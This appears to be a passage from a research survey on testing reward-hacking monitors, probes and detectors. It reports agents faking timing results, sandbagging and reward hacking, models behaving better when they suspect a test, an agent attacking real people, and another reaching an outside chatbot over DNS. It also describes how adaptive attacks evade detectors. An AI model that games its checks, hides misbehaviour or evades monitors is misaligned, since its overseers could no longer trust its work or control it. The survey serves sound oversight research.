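One design followed an existing benchmark and paired correct solutions written by people with wrong ones from GPT-4. Its results explained only 3% of the variation in γ between reward models. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the GPT-4 solutions 407, so a reward model could often choose correctly by length, much as image detectors relied on traces of the editing software. A design that compared three correct solutions with three wrong ones, all from randomly chosen models, explained 94% of the variation. But the designs that tracked γ most closely weren't the best at predicting the results of PPO training, and Kim and colleagues advise using γ as a tool, not as the goal.

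Malik and colleagues also compared natural and scripted errors while building their benchmark's test of factual accuracy. Some wrong answers came from models answering the question normally, and others from models told to include subtle factual errors. The natural errors were harder for reward models to detect. But as in *DataTrace*, the reward models probably ranked similarly either way, since scores on the different versions of the test had correlations above 0.85.

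A reward model can also choose the right answer for a bad reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) gives the example of replies to someone who froze during a presentation. A reward model prefers the better, more sympathetic reply, but because it has bullet points. A benchmark counts this choice as correct, while a policy trained with that reward model may learn to write bullet points.

One study examined reward models that explain their choices in words. Two of these, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, had almost identical accuracy on three benchmarks, yet a policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. On one of the benchmarks, RRM-32B gave an unsound reason for 59% of its correct choices and Qwen3-14B for 40%. Across the reward models in the study, accuracy alone correlated with training results at 0.22 to 0.38, compared with 0.92 to 0.96 for a score that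 also required a sound reason.

The contrast is probably exaggerated. The models compared on that benchmark ranged only from 73% to 76% in accuracy, too narrow a range for accuracy to explain much. Lai and colleagues had also trained several of the models, some specifically to give sound reasons. Still, accuracy does not easily explain the collapse under RRM-32B, and checking the reasons takes much less compute than a training run.

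A benchmark that matches the intended use can predict training results without such a check. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies with 17 reward models and compared the results with the reward models' accuracy on two benchmarks. Accuracy on CARE, the paper's own benchmark of cultural awareness, explained more than 60% of the variation in the policies' results, compared with less than 10% for M-RewardBench, a general multilingual benchmark.

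Scripted edits can also improve reward models. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) trained reward models to be more robust to transformed inputs such as rewordings. When they used these models to align a language model, its outputs won up to 59% of comparisons with outputs from a model aligned using a standard reward model. The advantage was modest, but it appeared in the language model's own answers and not only on the edited pairs.

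## Monitors and probes for reward hacking

METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes an AI agent whose task was to make a program run faster. The agent instead altered the clock that the scoring script would read, so that the program would seem to take a thousandth of its real running time. This is reward hacking, and training on that score would encourage it, just as training on a faulty reward model can encourage empty answers.

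Developers look for reward hacking with monitors, which read what an agent wrote and did, and with probes, which read its internal activations. Testing either requires transcripts that contain hacks. Unprompted hacks are hard to collect, so most test sets consist largely of hacks that a model produced on request.

### How monitors and probes score a transcript

METR's monitors are general-purpose language models prompted with instructions on what to look for. METR splits each long transcript into parts and repeats the first five messages in every part to show the monitor what the task was. The monitor gives a score from 0 to 10 and a reason for it.

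Monitors rarely gave scores between the two extremes, which limits the operator's control over false alarms. If nearly every transcript scores 0 or 10, moving the threshold from 3 to 7 barely changes which transcripts are flagged.

To build a probe, researchers record a model's activations on examples of hacking and of honest work, then fit a simple classifier that tells the two apart. For the activations h at one point in the text, the classifier calculates

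p = σ(w · h + b),

where w is a list of fitted weights, b is a fitted constant, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. A probe needs access to the model's internals, but it can raise an alarm while the model is still writing and might detect a hack that the text never mentions.

### Written, instructed and emergent hacks

The quickest way to get a hacking transcript is to have a language model write one. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to write TRACE, a benchmark of 268 transcripts with hacks and 249 without. Claude invented each entire conversation, including the user's messages and the agent's tool outputs. An unrelated detection method from *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) is also called TRACE.

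To build TRACE, Deshpande and colleagues told Claude to make the hacks emerge gradually and avoid obvious ones. They also asked for honest transcripts that would take some effort to recognise as honest. Three software engineers reviewed the results, accepted about 81% of them, and rated their realism at 2.96 out of 3 on average. Unlike FactCC's swapped names, TRACE is a scripted test designed to be difficult, so a monitor could do worse on it than on natural hacks.

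Another way is to tell a real agent to misbehave on a real task. METR did this for MALT, a dataset of 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks. It includes 1,505 runs in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed instructions to sandbag (deliberately perform below its ability) or behave in similar ways. METR also tried telling models to hack their rewards, but this did not work very well.

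Instructed agents often mentioned their instructions, which would have made detection trivial. METR had another model edit the agents' reasoning, so that "I'm supposed to sabotage this task" became "I want to sabotage this task". The same model edited every reasoning trace, including those from ordinary runs, so a monitor could not use signs of editing as a clue.

MALT also contains 103 emergent hacks, which agents carried out without being instructed to. METR found them by looking for unusual scores, searching for words such as "cheating" and "hack", and using automated classifiers. People then reviewed each one. These methods are more likely to find hacks that raised the score or that the agent discussed openly, and could easily have missed a failed hack that the agent didn't mention. Recall on the 103 may therefore overstate recall on emergent hacks in general.

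Researchers can also produce emergent hacks in bulk by training models on tasks with known loopholes. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) did 325 reinforcement learning runs on coding problems, which produced more than 19.3 million attempts. They recorded the attempts and any detected hacking at every step, and noted when hacks first made up at least half of the attempts. Models that hacked more often before training did not necessarily reach that point sooner.

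Deng and colleagues plan to release these records, which a tester could use to check whether a monitor that catches a model's early hacks still catches its later ones. But the runs cover only two loopholes and two small models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. The hacks are also the ones that the researchers' own detector found, so the data can't reveal any it missed.

### METR's results on natural and instructed runs

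METR's best monitor, GPT-5, had an AUROC of 0.96 on natural reward hacking and caught 87% of the hacks at a 5% false-positive rate. On instructed sandbagging, its AUROC was 0.91 and its recall was 78%. The natural cases were easier to detect, which is the opposite of what one would expect if scripted tests always overstated a detector's performance.

The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of naturalness, however, because the behaviours differ. Reward hacking usually leaves evidence in the agent's code, whereas sandbagging may leave evidence only in the agent's reasoning. When METR hid the reasoning from the monitor, detection of sandbagging got worse but detection of reward hacking hardly changed. A fair comparison would need natural and instructed examples of the same behaviour, but METR searched for natural sandbagging and found none of the serious kinds.

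The 87% recall figure is also imprecise because it is based on 103 natural hacks, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 79% to 92%. METR estimated that its staff could cope with a 5% false-positive rate during an evaluation. At that rate, if 20 of 1,000 runs contained hacks, the monitor would catch about 17 of them and wrongly flag 49 honest runs, so about one flag in four would be correct.

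Monitors missed some obvious manipulation. In one run, the agent's code openly altered the clock, and a comment described the change as a performance trick. A monitor based on o4-mini gave the run a score of 0, and its written explanation was that the agent had made valid improvements without manipulating any timers. METR thinks better prompts and more capable monitors would fix many such failures.

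METR also warns that its instructed examples are often obvious and that agents might learn to hide their behaviour much better. It considers a strong result on MALT neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real risks.

### RH-Detect

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined material from eleven public datasets, including MALT and TRACE, into one benchmark of 92,761 records. It tested six language models as monitors on 5,021 free-form transcripts from six of the datasets. Each monitor estimated the probability that a transcript contained reward hacking, and an estimate of at least 50% counted as a flag.

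Qwen 3.5 Flash had the best AUROC, 0.962, with a false-positive rate of 3.5%. This AUROC pools all the datasets, so it partly reflects comparisons between an easy hack in one dataset and an easy honest transcript in another. When calculated separately for each dataset, its AUROC averaged 0.943. GPT-5 Nano had a pooled AUROC of 0.817 and a false-positive rate of 35%.

The four strongest monitors with results on all six datasets were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on MALT and TRACE than on the other four datasets, and their recall was 25 to 28 points lower. MALT and TRACE are the two datasets in which agents use tools over many turns, and Quan and colleagues conclude that monitoring such agents most needs improvement. MALT also contains natural hacks, so the drop might look like evidence that monitors struggle with them.

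Quan and colleagues' comparison of two groups of datasets isn't clean evidence on this question. They point out that the groups differ in length, tasks, tool format, types of hack, how the labels were checked and how the hacks were obtained. Each record states whether someone deliberately elicited the behaviour, but the paper doesn't break its results down by this field.

The paper reports accuracy for each category of hack, which makes it possible to roughly separate the MALT and TRACE results. Under the paper's rules for assigning categories, all 407 transcripts in the "deception" category come from MALT, and the test includes only 419 MALT transcripts. Subtracting the 407 from the combined results leaves a remainder that is almost entirely TRACE, so the last column below is an estimate.

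| Monitor | Four other datasets | MALT and TRACE together | MALT (407 of 419) | Mostly TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 96.1% | 80.2% | 90.9% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.9% | 82.5% | 92.1% | 75% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 91.9% | 81.2% | 90.6% | 74% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 88.3% | 76.2% | 89.8% | 65% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 73.6% | 83.0% | 90.4% | 77% |

Most of the drop comes from TRACE, whose hacks are entirely scripted. On MALT, the four strongest monitors were at most about 5 points less accurate than on the other datasets, and Llama 4 Scout was slightly more accurate. Long transcripts with tool use therefore can't fully explain the drop. However, the test excluded transcripts above 32,000 tokens, about a quarter of those in MALT.

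By the same counts, at most 7% of the hacks in the test are natural. About 193 of the 419 MALT transcripts contain hacks, and at most 12 of those can be natural, because the rest are in the category for sabotage that METR had requested. The only other natural hacks are 167 from Countdown-Code, an environment with a built-in check for its loophole.

In Countdown-Code, a model has to reach a target number by combining given numbers, and it can edit the file that checks its answer. The four strongest monitors were 98% to nearly 100% accurate on these transcripts. This is encouraging because nobody requested the hacks, but they all leave the same visible change. Quan and colleagues labelled a transcript as hacking if the model had removed one particular check from the file.

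Two more datasets were added to RH-Detect too late for the experiments. One, CheatBench, has about 840 unprompted hacks by agents, several times as many as the whole test contained. Results on it could provide much more evidence about natural hacking.

TRACE proved hard in Deshpande and colleagues' own tests. GPT-5.2 scored 45% when it judged transcripts one at a time and 63% when it judged them in groups. The score is an F1 averaged over hacking and honest transcripts, and a monitor that flagged nothing would score about 33%. Claude Opus 4.5, which had written the transcripts, flagged no honest ones when used as a monitor but missed most of the hacks.

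Monitors often missed a hack in TRACE because the user in the story had accepted the work. This may be a mistake or a disagreement about the label, since a user may knowingly accept a shortcut. Grouping solutions probably helped because monitors could compare a suspicious solution with honest ones. Grouping helped most when 90% of the solutions were honest, which may be closer to practice than the even split in most benchmarks.

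### Training a monitor on other hacks

Quan and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to detect reward hacking. They held out one dataset at a time, trained the model on the other five, and tested it on the one held out.

| Held-out dataset | How the hacks arose | AUROC before training | AUROC after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jozdien | On request | 0.745 | 0.984 |
| MALT | Mostly on request | 0.881 | 0.937 |
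| Countdown-Code | Unprompted | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| TRACE | On request | 0.716 | 0.742 |
| Matonski | On request | 0.977 | 0.982 |
| School of Reward Hacks | On request | 0.869 | 0.729 |

The changes range from a gain of 0.239 to a loss of 0.140. Both extremes occurred on requested hacks, so whether the hacks were natural doesn't explain the pattern. For Countdown-Code, training almost entirely on requested hacks helped the monitor detect unprompted ones, and accuracy at the fixed threshold rose from 76% to 97%. Training FactCC on swapped names did not similarly help it detect real errors on XSum, although removing a check from a file is a much simpler fault than most errors in news summaries.

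Training made the monitor extremely confident in some of its wrong answers, a problem that AUROC does not show. On TRACE, AUROC rose slightly, but accuracy fell from 57.6% to 56.7% and average log loss rose from 0.82 to 3.71. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, so a monitor that gave every correct label a probability of about 2.5% would also have a log loss of 3.71. An operator who read the monitor's scores as probabilities would trust these wrong answers.

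Changing the format lowered the monitors' performance more than changing the dataset did. RH-Detect also contains multiple-choice questions in which one answer, for example, flatters the user. Monitors trained on free-form transcripts had an AUROC of 0.997 on new free-form transcripts and 0.445 on the multiple-choice questions. Monitors trained on multiple-choice questions scored 0.999 on that format and 0.492 on free-form transcripts. Before training, the same model had scored 0.783 on free-form transcripts and 0.587 on multiple choice, so training on one format removed whatever ability it had on the other.

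A monitor's performance can also depend on what it is shown. When Quan and colleagues removed the agents' reasoning from the transcripts, the AUROC of the untrained Qwen3.5-4B rose from 0.779 to 0.849, but that of Qwen 3.5 Flash, measured on a smaller set of transcripts, fell from 0.977 to 0.950. A test result therefore applies to a monitor with a particular kind of input, and it may not hold if an operator shortens the transcripts to save money.

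### A probe trained on requested hacks

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, tested probes on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained one version of each model on ordinary instructions and answers, and another on School of Reward Hacks, a collection of answers that exploit a stated grading rule. In one example, a recommendation letter is graded partly on how many positive words it contains.

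They recorded activations from the last four layers of both versions and converted them into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations as a combination of a few active features. For each layer, they then trained a classifier to tell which version of the model had produced the activations. The score for a whole answer is an average over its words and the monitored layers:

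P(hack) = average over t and ℓ of σ(w_ℓ · z_tℓ + b_ℓ),

where z_tℓ is the set of features at word t in layer ℓ. The probe flags the answer if the average is at least 0.5. This rule suits a model whose whole answer is a hack, but it could miss a brief one. If a hack takes up 5% of a long transcript and scores 0.95 there, while the rest scores 0.05, the average is only 0.095.

To test the probe, Wilhelm and colleagues made more versions of each model from mixtures of the two kinds of data. They compared the probe's flags with GPT-4o's judgements of the answers.

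| Hacking examples in the training mixture | F1, Falcon | F1, Llama | F1, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

The probe had seen none of the mixed versions, so it transferred to new models. But all of these models had learned to hack from School of Reward Hacks, as had the model used to train the probe. Despite "emergent" in the paper's title, the hacks didn't arise in reinforcement learning or ordinary use, so the study doesn't measure recall on hacks that do. School of Reward Hacks was also the dataset on which Quan and colleagues' monitor did worse after training on other data, which suggests that its hacks differ from those in other sources.

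The classifier's training labels also raise a doubt, because they marked which version of the model wrote an answer, not whether the answer was a hack. Minder and colleagues found that narrow training leaves readable traces in a model's activations, so the classifier could be detecting traces of training on School of Reward Hacks even in honest answers. Its agreement with GPT-4o is some evidence against this, but the most useful check would be its false-positive rate on honest answers from the mixed versions.

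Wilhelm and colleagues don't report that rate, and F1 can't replace it. An F1 of 0.90 could mean that the probe catches 82% of hacks with no false alarms, or that it catches all of them but 18% of its flags are wrong. The perfect score in the first row means that the probe agreed with GPT-4o in every case on the ordinary version, but the probe was trained on activations from that same version.

In Llama, the probe's score was highest early in the reasoning and then declined, while in Qwen it rose towards the end. An operator who relied on early warnings would probably do worse with Qwen.

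Probes for deception are even harder to validate. A removed check is visible in a file, but a false statement doesn't establish that a model meant to deceive, as Smith and colleagues' example of the secret agent shows. Anthropic's test on sleeper agents avoided this problem only because researchers had planted the behaviour. Measuring a probe's recall on natural deception requires natural cases with reliable labels. METR's unsuccessful search for serious natural sandbagging suggests that such cases are hard to find, and METR adds that a sophisticated case could look just like a weaker model's work.

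Deng and colleagues warn that a model may learn to hide its hacking if the training reward includes a monitor, and models can likewise learn to lower a probe's score. Tests with scripted attacks can also give very different results for the same monitor. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) measured miss rates from 0.5% to 23% for a former OpenAI monitor, depending on how they had produced the test cases.

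### Models that recognise a test

AI models can behave well because they suspect they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested for this with a honeypot, a task with a deliberate opportunity to cheat. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts. When peralice added a line to tell the model that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%.

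Fable 5.2 cheated in almost none of the attempts at most other honeypots in the same benchmark, but it cheated on a task from an ordinary coding benchmark that happened to have real flaws. The work took a few days and covered a small number of tasks, and peralice calls the results very tentative. If they hold more widely, honeypots will produce fewer and fewer hacks for testing monitors, and those hacks will come from situations that the model didn't recognise or treat as tests.

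The study also shows how easily a tester can mistake a hack for an honest solution. At first peralice thought some of the automated grader's flags were false positives, because Fable 5.2's descriptions of its solutions sounded honest. Looking more closely, peralice found that the numbers in the descriptions differed from those in the code in ways that mattered.

Anthropic looks for the same effect in its own audits by examining a model's internal activations. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company found awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice by another of its models, Claude Mythos 5.2, in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that the figure doesn't show how much the behaviour changed or in which direction. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether the audits make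 the model look safer than it is.

Models can also mistake reality for a test. In July 2026, during a hacking-skills evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Claude Mythos 5 attempted to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

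Such reasoning could lead a monitor that reads it to mistake a real attack for part of an exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model writes that it believes it is in a simulation.

### Documented incidents

Real incidents avoid the problem of artificial tests, but few are public. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's report *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. These aren't a random sample, because OpenAI can only publish cases that somebody or something noticed, and the cases a monitor misses are the least likely to be included. Even if they were a random sample and a monitor flagged all 19, its true recall could be as low as about 85%.

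The incidents show that monitors can catch unplanned misbehaviour. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) cites an OpenAI case in which an agent used DNS, the internet's address system, to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the agent's run continued for another two and a half hours. A test would count this case as detected without recording that the run continued.

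Rein notes that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in the agents' reasoning and in system logs, and that current models still seem relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers. That may be changing. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports signs from pre-release tests that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are doing so faster than the institute expected.

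A monitor's recall also depends on whether the evidence reaches it intact. Rein therefore argues that developers should treat an agent's transcripts as untrusted input and protect the systems that record and display them as critical security infrastructure. MALT and TRACE give monitors complete transcripts, so their results don't cover an agent that can alter its own transcripts.

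## How to test a detector so that the result predicts its use

Suppose a company runs coding agents on 20,000 tasks a month and wants a monitor that flags reward hacking. It could measure recall on a public benchmark and stop there. But that figure may not hold for its own agents, for other kinds of hack, or for hacks that have been through some process that selects what the monitor misses. Covering all of these takes several steps:

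1. State what the detector must catch and who might evade it.
2. Set the threshold on clean data from the place of use.
3. Test scripted cases and report each type separately.
4. Test cases from held-out sources.
5. Test natural cases, including some that the detector did not flag.
6. Test an opponent who adapts to the detector.
7. Repeat the tests after the detector or its surroundings change.

### What to catch and who might evade it

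An agent that deletes a failing test has probably cheated, unless the user asked it to. The company needs written rules for such cases before it labels any runs. Two reviewers should then label the same sample independently. If they disagree about 15 runs in 100, a high recall measured against one reviewer's labels may not hold against the other's.

The company also has to state its assumptions about who might evade the monitor. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences for AI models, defines a threat model as assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without one, it is often impossible to say what result would disprove a claim of robustness. The company might assume that its agents aim for a high task score, know nothing about the monitor, and can edit files in their workspace but not their own transcripts.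 If it later rewards agents for runs that the monitor passes, those assumptions will underestimate the agents, because training will favour behaviour that the monitor misses, just as it favours flaws that a reward model misses.

Carlini and colleagues advise testers to assume the attacker knows how the defence works. A developer can keep some information secret, but it should be easy to replace after a leak and impossible to extract by querying the system. The random choice of runs for next week's audit meets both conditions, but a fixed threshold fails the second because anyone who can submit cases and see which are flagged can estimate it.

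### A threshold from local data

Reviewers now collect 1,000 honest runs by the company's own agents, and the company sets the threshold so that the monitor flags ten of them. The sample should include honest work that looks suspicious, such as legitimate changes to test files, about as often as it occurs in practice.

A sample of 100 honest runs is too small to set a 1% false-positive threshold precisely, because only one run would exceed it. If the monitor flags everything above the second-highest score in that sample, its true false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 5.4%, with 95% confidence. With 1,000 honest runs and a threshold that flags ten of them, the range narrows to about 0.5% to 1.8%.

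The company chose the threshold to fit those 1,000 runs, so it needs new ones to measure the false-positive rate fairly. In this example, the monitor flags 7 of 500 new honest runs, or 1.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.6% to 2.9%.

This check shows how many false alarms to expect but not what the monitor catches. Recall still needs to be reported with the false-positive rate. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) gives an AI code auditor's 30.0% recall only together with its 16.0% false-positive rate.

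### Scripted cases and held-out sources

The company next makes 100 scripted hacks of each of three types, in which the agent edits the tests, writes the expected answers directly into the program, or alters the timer. The monitor catches 97, 91 and 58 of these, respectively. The average of 82% would hide the monitor's weakness on timer hacks.

A perfect score also needs care. If a detector misses none of n cases, the highest miss rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

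(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

With no misses in 33 cases, the true miss rate could be as high as 9%. Lowering this limit to 1% takes about 297 cases with no misses. This calculation assumes that the cases are independent, so 297 variations on one hack are much weaker evidence than 297 different hacks.

Scripted cases are most useful for finding weaknesses. The result for timers gives the developers a specific problem to fix, and they can rerun the test afterwards. But a good score could depend on features of the script, so the next test uses material that somebody else made.

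Early work on adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes calculated to make a classifier err, showed the value of testing detectors on a second source of data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined ten methods for detecting such inputs. When the attacker was unaware of the detector, two of the methods caught about 98% of altered pictures of handwritten digits. On small colour photographs, they caught 70% of the altered pictures but wrongly flagged 40% of the unaltered ones. The inventors of these two methods had not claimed that they would work on photographs, but a reader who saw only the results for digits might have expected them to.

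One held-out source is rarely enough. RH-Detect held out one dataset at a time and found that training helped on most of them but hurt on one. The company should use several sources if it can, keep the threshold fixed, and report the worst result as well as the average. It should also check that the sources differ, because two datasets from the same language model may share patterns. Good results on several sources make it less likely that the monitor has learned the quirks of one dataset, but they don't show what it will catch among the company's own agents.

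### Audits of unflagged cases

If evaluators look for natural hacks only among the runs that the monitor flagged, they learn nothing about the hacks it missed.

*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) shows how misleading it can be to check only precision in economics. The study used a language model to label job advertisements as remote or not, then used the labels to estimate how remote jobs differ in pay. Removing the jobs wrongly labelled remote changed the estimate by less than 0.01 log points, or about 1%, so a check of precision would have revealed no problem. Remote jobs that the model had missed distorted the estimate. In the groups of advertisements where remote work was most likely, up to 26% of those not labelled remote were in fact remote.

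To find missed hacks, the company has to read a random sample of unflagged runs. Suppose the monitor flags 300 of one month's 20,000 runs, and reviewers confirm that 90 of these contain hacks. They then read 600 of the 19,700 unflagged runs, chosen at random, and find two more hacks. The estimated recall is

C ÷ (C + U × m/n) = 90 ÷ (90 + 19,700 × 2/600) = 58%,

where C is the number of confirmed hacks among the flagged runs, U is the number of unflagged runs, and m is the number of hacks found among the n runs in the audit.

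The estimate is very uncertain because it depends on two hacks. The 95% interval for the share of unflagged runs with hacks is about 0.04% to 1.2%, which corresponds to recall between 28% and 92%. Even so, the company has learned that the monitor probably misses dozens of hacks a month, which it could not have learned by checking any number of flagged runs.

Audit results can also be misleading when positives are rare. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) distinguishes the share of all items that are missed positives from the share of positives that are missed. If 1% of runs contain hacks, an audit establishing that missed hacks make up at most 0.5% of all runs guarantees only that recall is at least 50%.

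*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) suggests aiming for about 100 labelled positives to get a useful estimate of recall. About 0.8% of the company's runs contain hacks, so finding 100 by purely random sampling would mean reading nearly 13,000 runs. The company can save effort by auditing a larger share of the runs that scored just below the threshold and giving each of them less weight in the estimate. It must still give every unflagged run some chance of selection, or the audit will miss the hacks that the monitor scores lowest. It can also combine several months of audits if neither the monitor nor the agents changed during that time.

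An audit can only be as accurate as the reviewers who label its examples. For deception, Smith and colleagues consider taking labels from a model's written reasoning, which sometimes includes an explicit intention to deceive. These labels are usually clear, but they count deception as honest whenever the reasoning doesn't mention it. A detector that only recognises explicit talk of deceiving would then look as good as one that recognises deception.

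The company can also use the hacks found in an audit to make matched variants, which are copies of a case that differ in one respect. It can take a run with a natural hack and replace only the cheating part with honest work. If the monitor flags both versions, it may be responding to something other than the hack. The company can also plant a scripted hack in the repaired run and compare the monitor's scores for the natural and scripted versions, as Mahmud did with chip designs. ARB's comparison of rewritten texts with their human originals controlled for topic in a similar way. Matched variants help explain why a detector succeeds or fails, but they can't show how often either happens in use.

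### Environments that record cheating

A tester can avoid much of the labelling by giving an agent an opportunity to cheat and recording whether the agent takes it. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, published in May 2026, built such tests from existing text games. They gave the agent a simulated file system alongside each game and planted one of four opportunities in it:

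- a hidden file that contains the solution
- a bug in the game's code that the agent can read about and exploit
- a file that reveals the opponent's instructions
- a file whose contents are added to what the opponent sees

In a version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, for example, the bug lets the player put a larger disk on a smaller one. Software handles every action and records when the agent reads the solution file or makes the illegal move, so no person or language model has to judge the transcript.

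Roth and colleagues tested twelve models on 21 games, in sequences of three. The models took a planted opportunity in 17% of sequences on average, but the rate varied widely by opportunity. GLM-5.1 read the opponent's instructions in 60% of sequences and edited them in 6%. GPT-5.4 never read a hidden solution but exploited a bug in 28% of sequences.

The study measured how often models cheat, but its method can also supply labelled transcripts for testing a monitor. The company would give the monitor the transcripts without the environment's records and count how many of the recorded hacks the monitor flags. As Roth and colleagues acknowledge, the base environment must have no other bugs. Otherwise, the software would record an unplanned hack as honest play and count a correct flag as a false alarm. File names should also vary between environments, because a monitor trained on some of the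 environments could learn to flag a particular name.

Whether a planted opportunity produces natural behaviour is debatable. The agent chooses to cheat without being told to, which makes these hacks more natural than those in TRACE or most of MALT. But the tester decides how tempting the opportunity is. Hack rates generally rose as the games got harder, so the tester's choice of difficulty partly determines how many hacks occur, and perhaps which kinds.

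Some of the recorded hacks may not be cheating. The instructions for the word game Wordle don't forbid reading other files, and an agent may open one out of curiosity. Roth and colleagues argue that most of the hacks are deliberate, because some models acknowledged the rules in their reasoning before breaking them, and models that had hacked once almost always did so again. The repetition is weaker evidence than it seems, since an agent that saw nothing wrong with opening the file would also open it again. Better evidence comes from explicitly forbidding hacking in the instructions, which lowered the hack rate in all five models tested, but not to zero.

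Smith and colleagues also suggest varying the situation in this way to distinguish a calculated action from a habit. They compare it to studying a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. Seeing what it does when the owner is sceptical helps to tell which. A tester could likewise check whether an agent still opens the solution file when the file is no use to it.

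A planted opportunity can also make an agent suspect a test. Fable 5.2, for example, cheated less on honeypots once it knew they belonged to a benchmark. Recall on recorded hacks therefore applies to agents that took a known kind of opportunity in a game. It complements an audit of real runs, which contains far fewer hacks, but ones that occurred in the company's own work.

### How earlier defences failed

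None of the tests so far involves an opponent who responds to the detector, and such an opponent can change the results greatly. In an early study by Carlini and Wagner, one of the ten detectors caught 98.5% of altered digits when the attacker was unaware of it. When they designed the attack to evade that detector, it succeeded every time, and the average size of the change to the picture rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

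The first attack designed for a detector may be too weak. Another of the ten detectors checked whether the classifier's answer stayed the same when parts of it were randomly switched off. Carlini and Wagner built an attack for this detector, which still caught 60% of the altered pictures. They worked out why the attack had failed, changed what it optimised, and evaded the detector 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have reported a recall of 60% instead of 2%. They still considered this the only detector of the ten not completely broken, because evading it took much larger changes. On digits, those changes were close to what a person would notice.

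Over the next three years, researchers began routinely testing their own defences with adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr et al., 2020) examined thirteen published defences, nearly all of which had been through such a test, and found a way around every one. A common fault was that developers had reused an attack designed for an earlier defence. With one detector set to a 5% false-positive rate, accuracy under attack was 30% in the original test and 11% in the paper's. The thirteen were chosen to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't mean that every defence fails, but it does show that a developer's own adaptive test can be badly wrong. The same has since happened with defences for language models, which stopped almost every attack in their developers' tests and then failed against attackers who adapted to them.

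*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified. If the developers change the defence, the attacker must account for the change. The paper compares a final adaptive attack to evaluating a model on test data. Developers who retrain a detector on successful attacks can't use those attacks to show that the new version is robust, just as they can't test a model on its training examples.

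### Access, budget and weak attacks

When the company runs an adaptive test, it should state what the attacker could see. It should test the monitor against at least an attacker who sees only its flags and one who sees its scores and written reasons. If the monitor is a public model with a prompt that might leak, it is also worth testing against an attacker who has a full copy of the monitor.

The number of attempts an attacker gets matters as much as its access. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li tested AI agents against an automated attacker that could see their earlier replies and change its approach between rounds. The attacker succeeded on its first turn at most 1% of the time. It had no chance to adapt by then, so a test that stopped after one turn would not measure adaptation. Reporting success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts lets readers find the figure closest to the attacker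 they expect.

If the tester tries several attacks, the result should record the best one against each case. For n cases and a set A of attacks,

recall under attack = average over cases x of min over a in A of D(a(x)),

where D is 1 if the detector flags the altered case and 0 if it doesn't. Unlike separate miss rates for each attack, this figure accounts for cases that more than one attack gets past the detector.

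Carlini and colleagues give many checks for telling a strong defence from a weak attack. In an adaptive test of a detector, these results should make the tester suspicious:

- The attack succeeds less often when it may make larger changes.
- Doubling the number of attempts still raises its success rate.
- It fails even when it may change anything.
- An attacker with a copy of the detector does worse than one without.
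- It fails against a detector that the tester has deliberately weakened.

The third result should be impossible, because an attacker who is allowed to change anything can submit a clean case. The fourth result occurred in GradEscape's tests on CheckGPT, which suggests that the attack using a copy could have been stronger.

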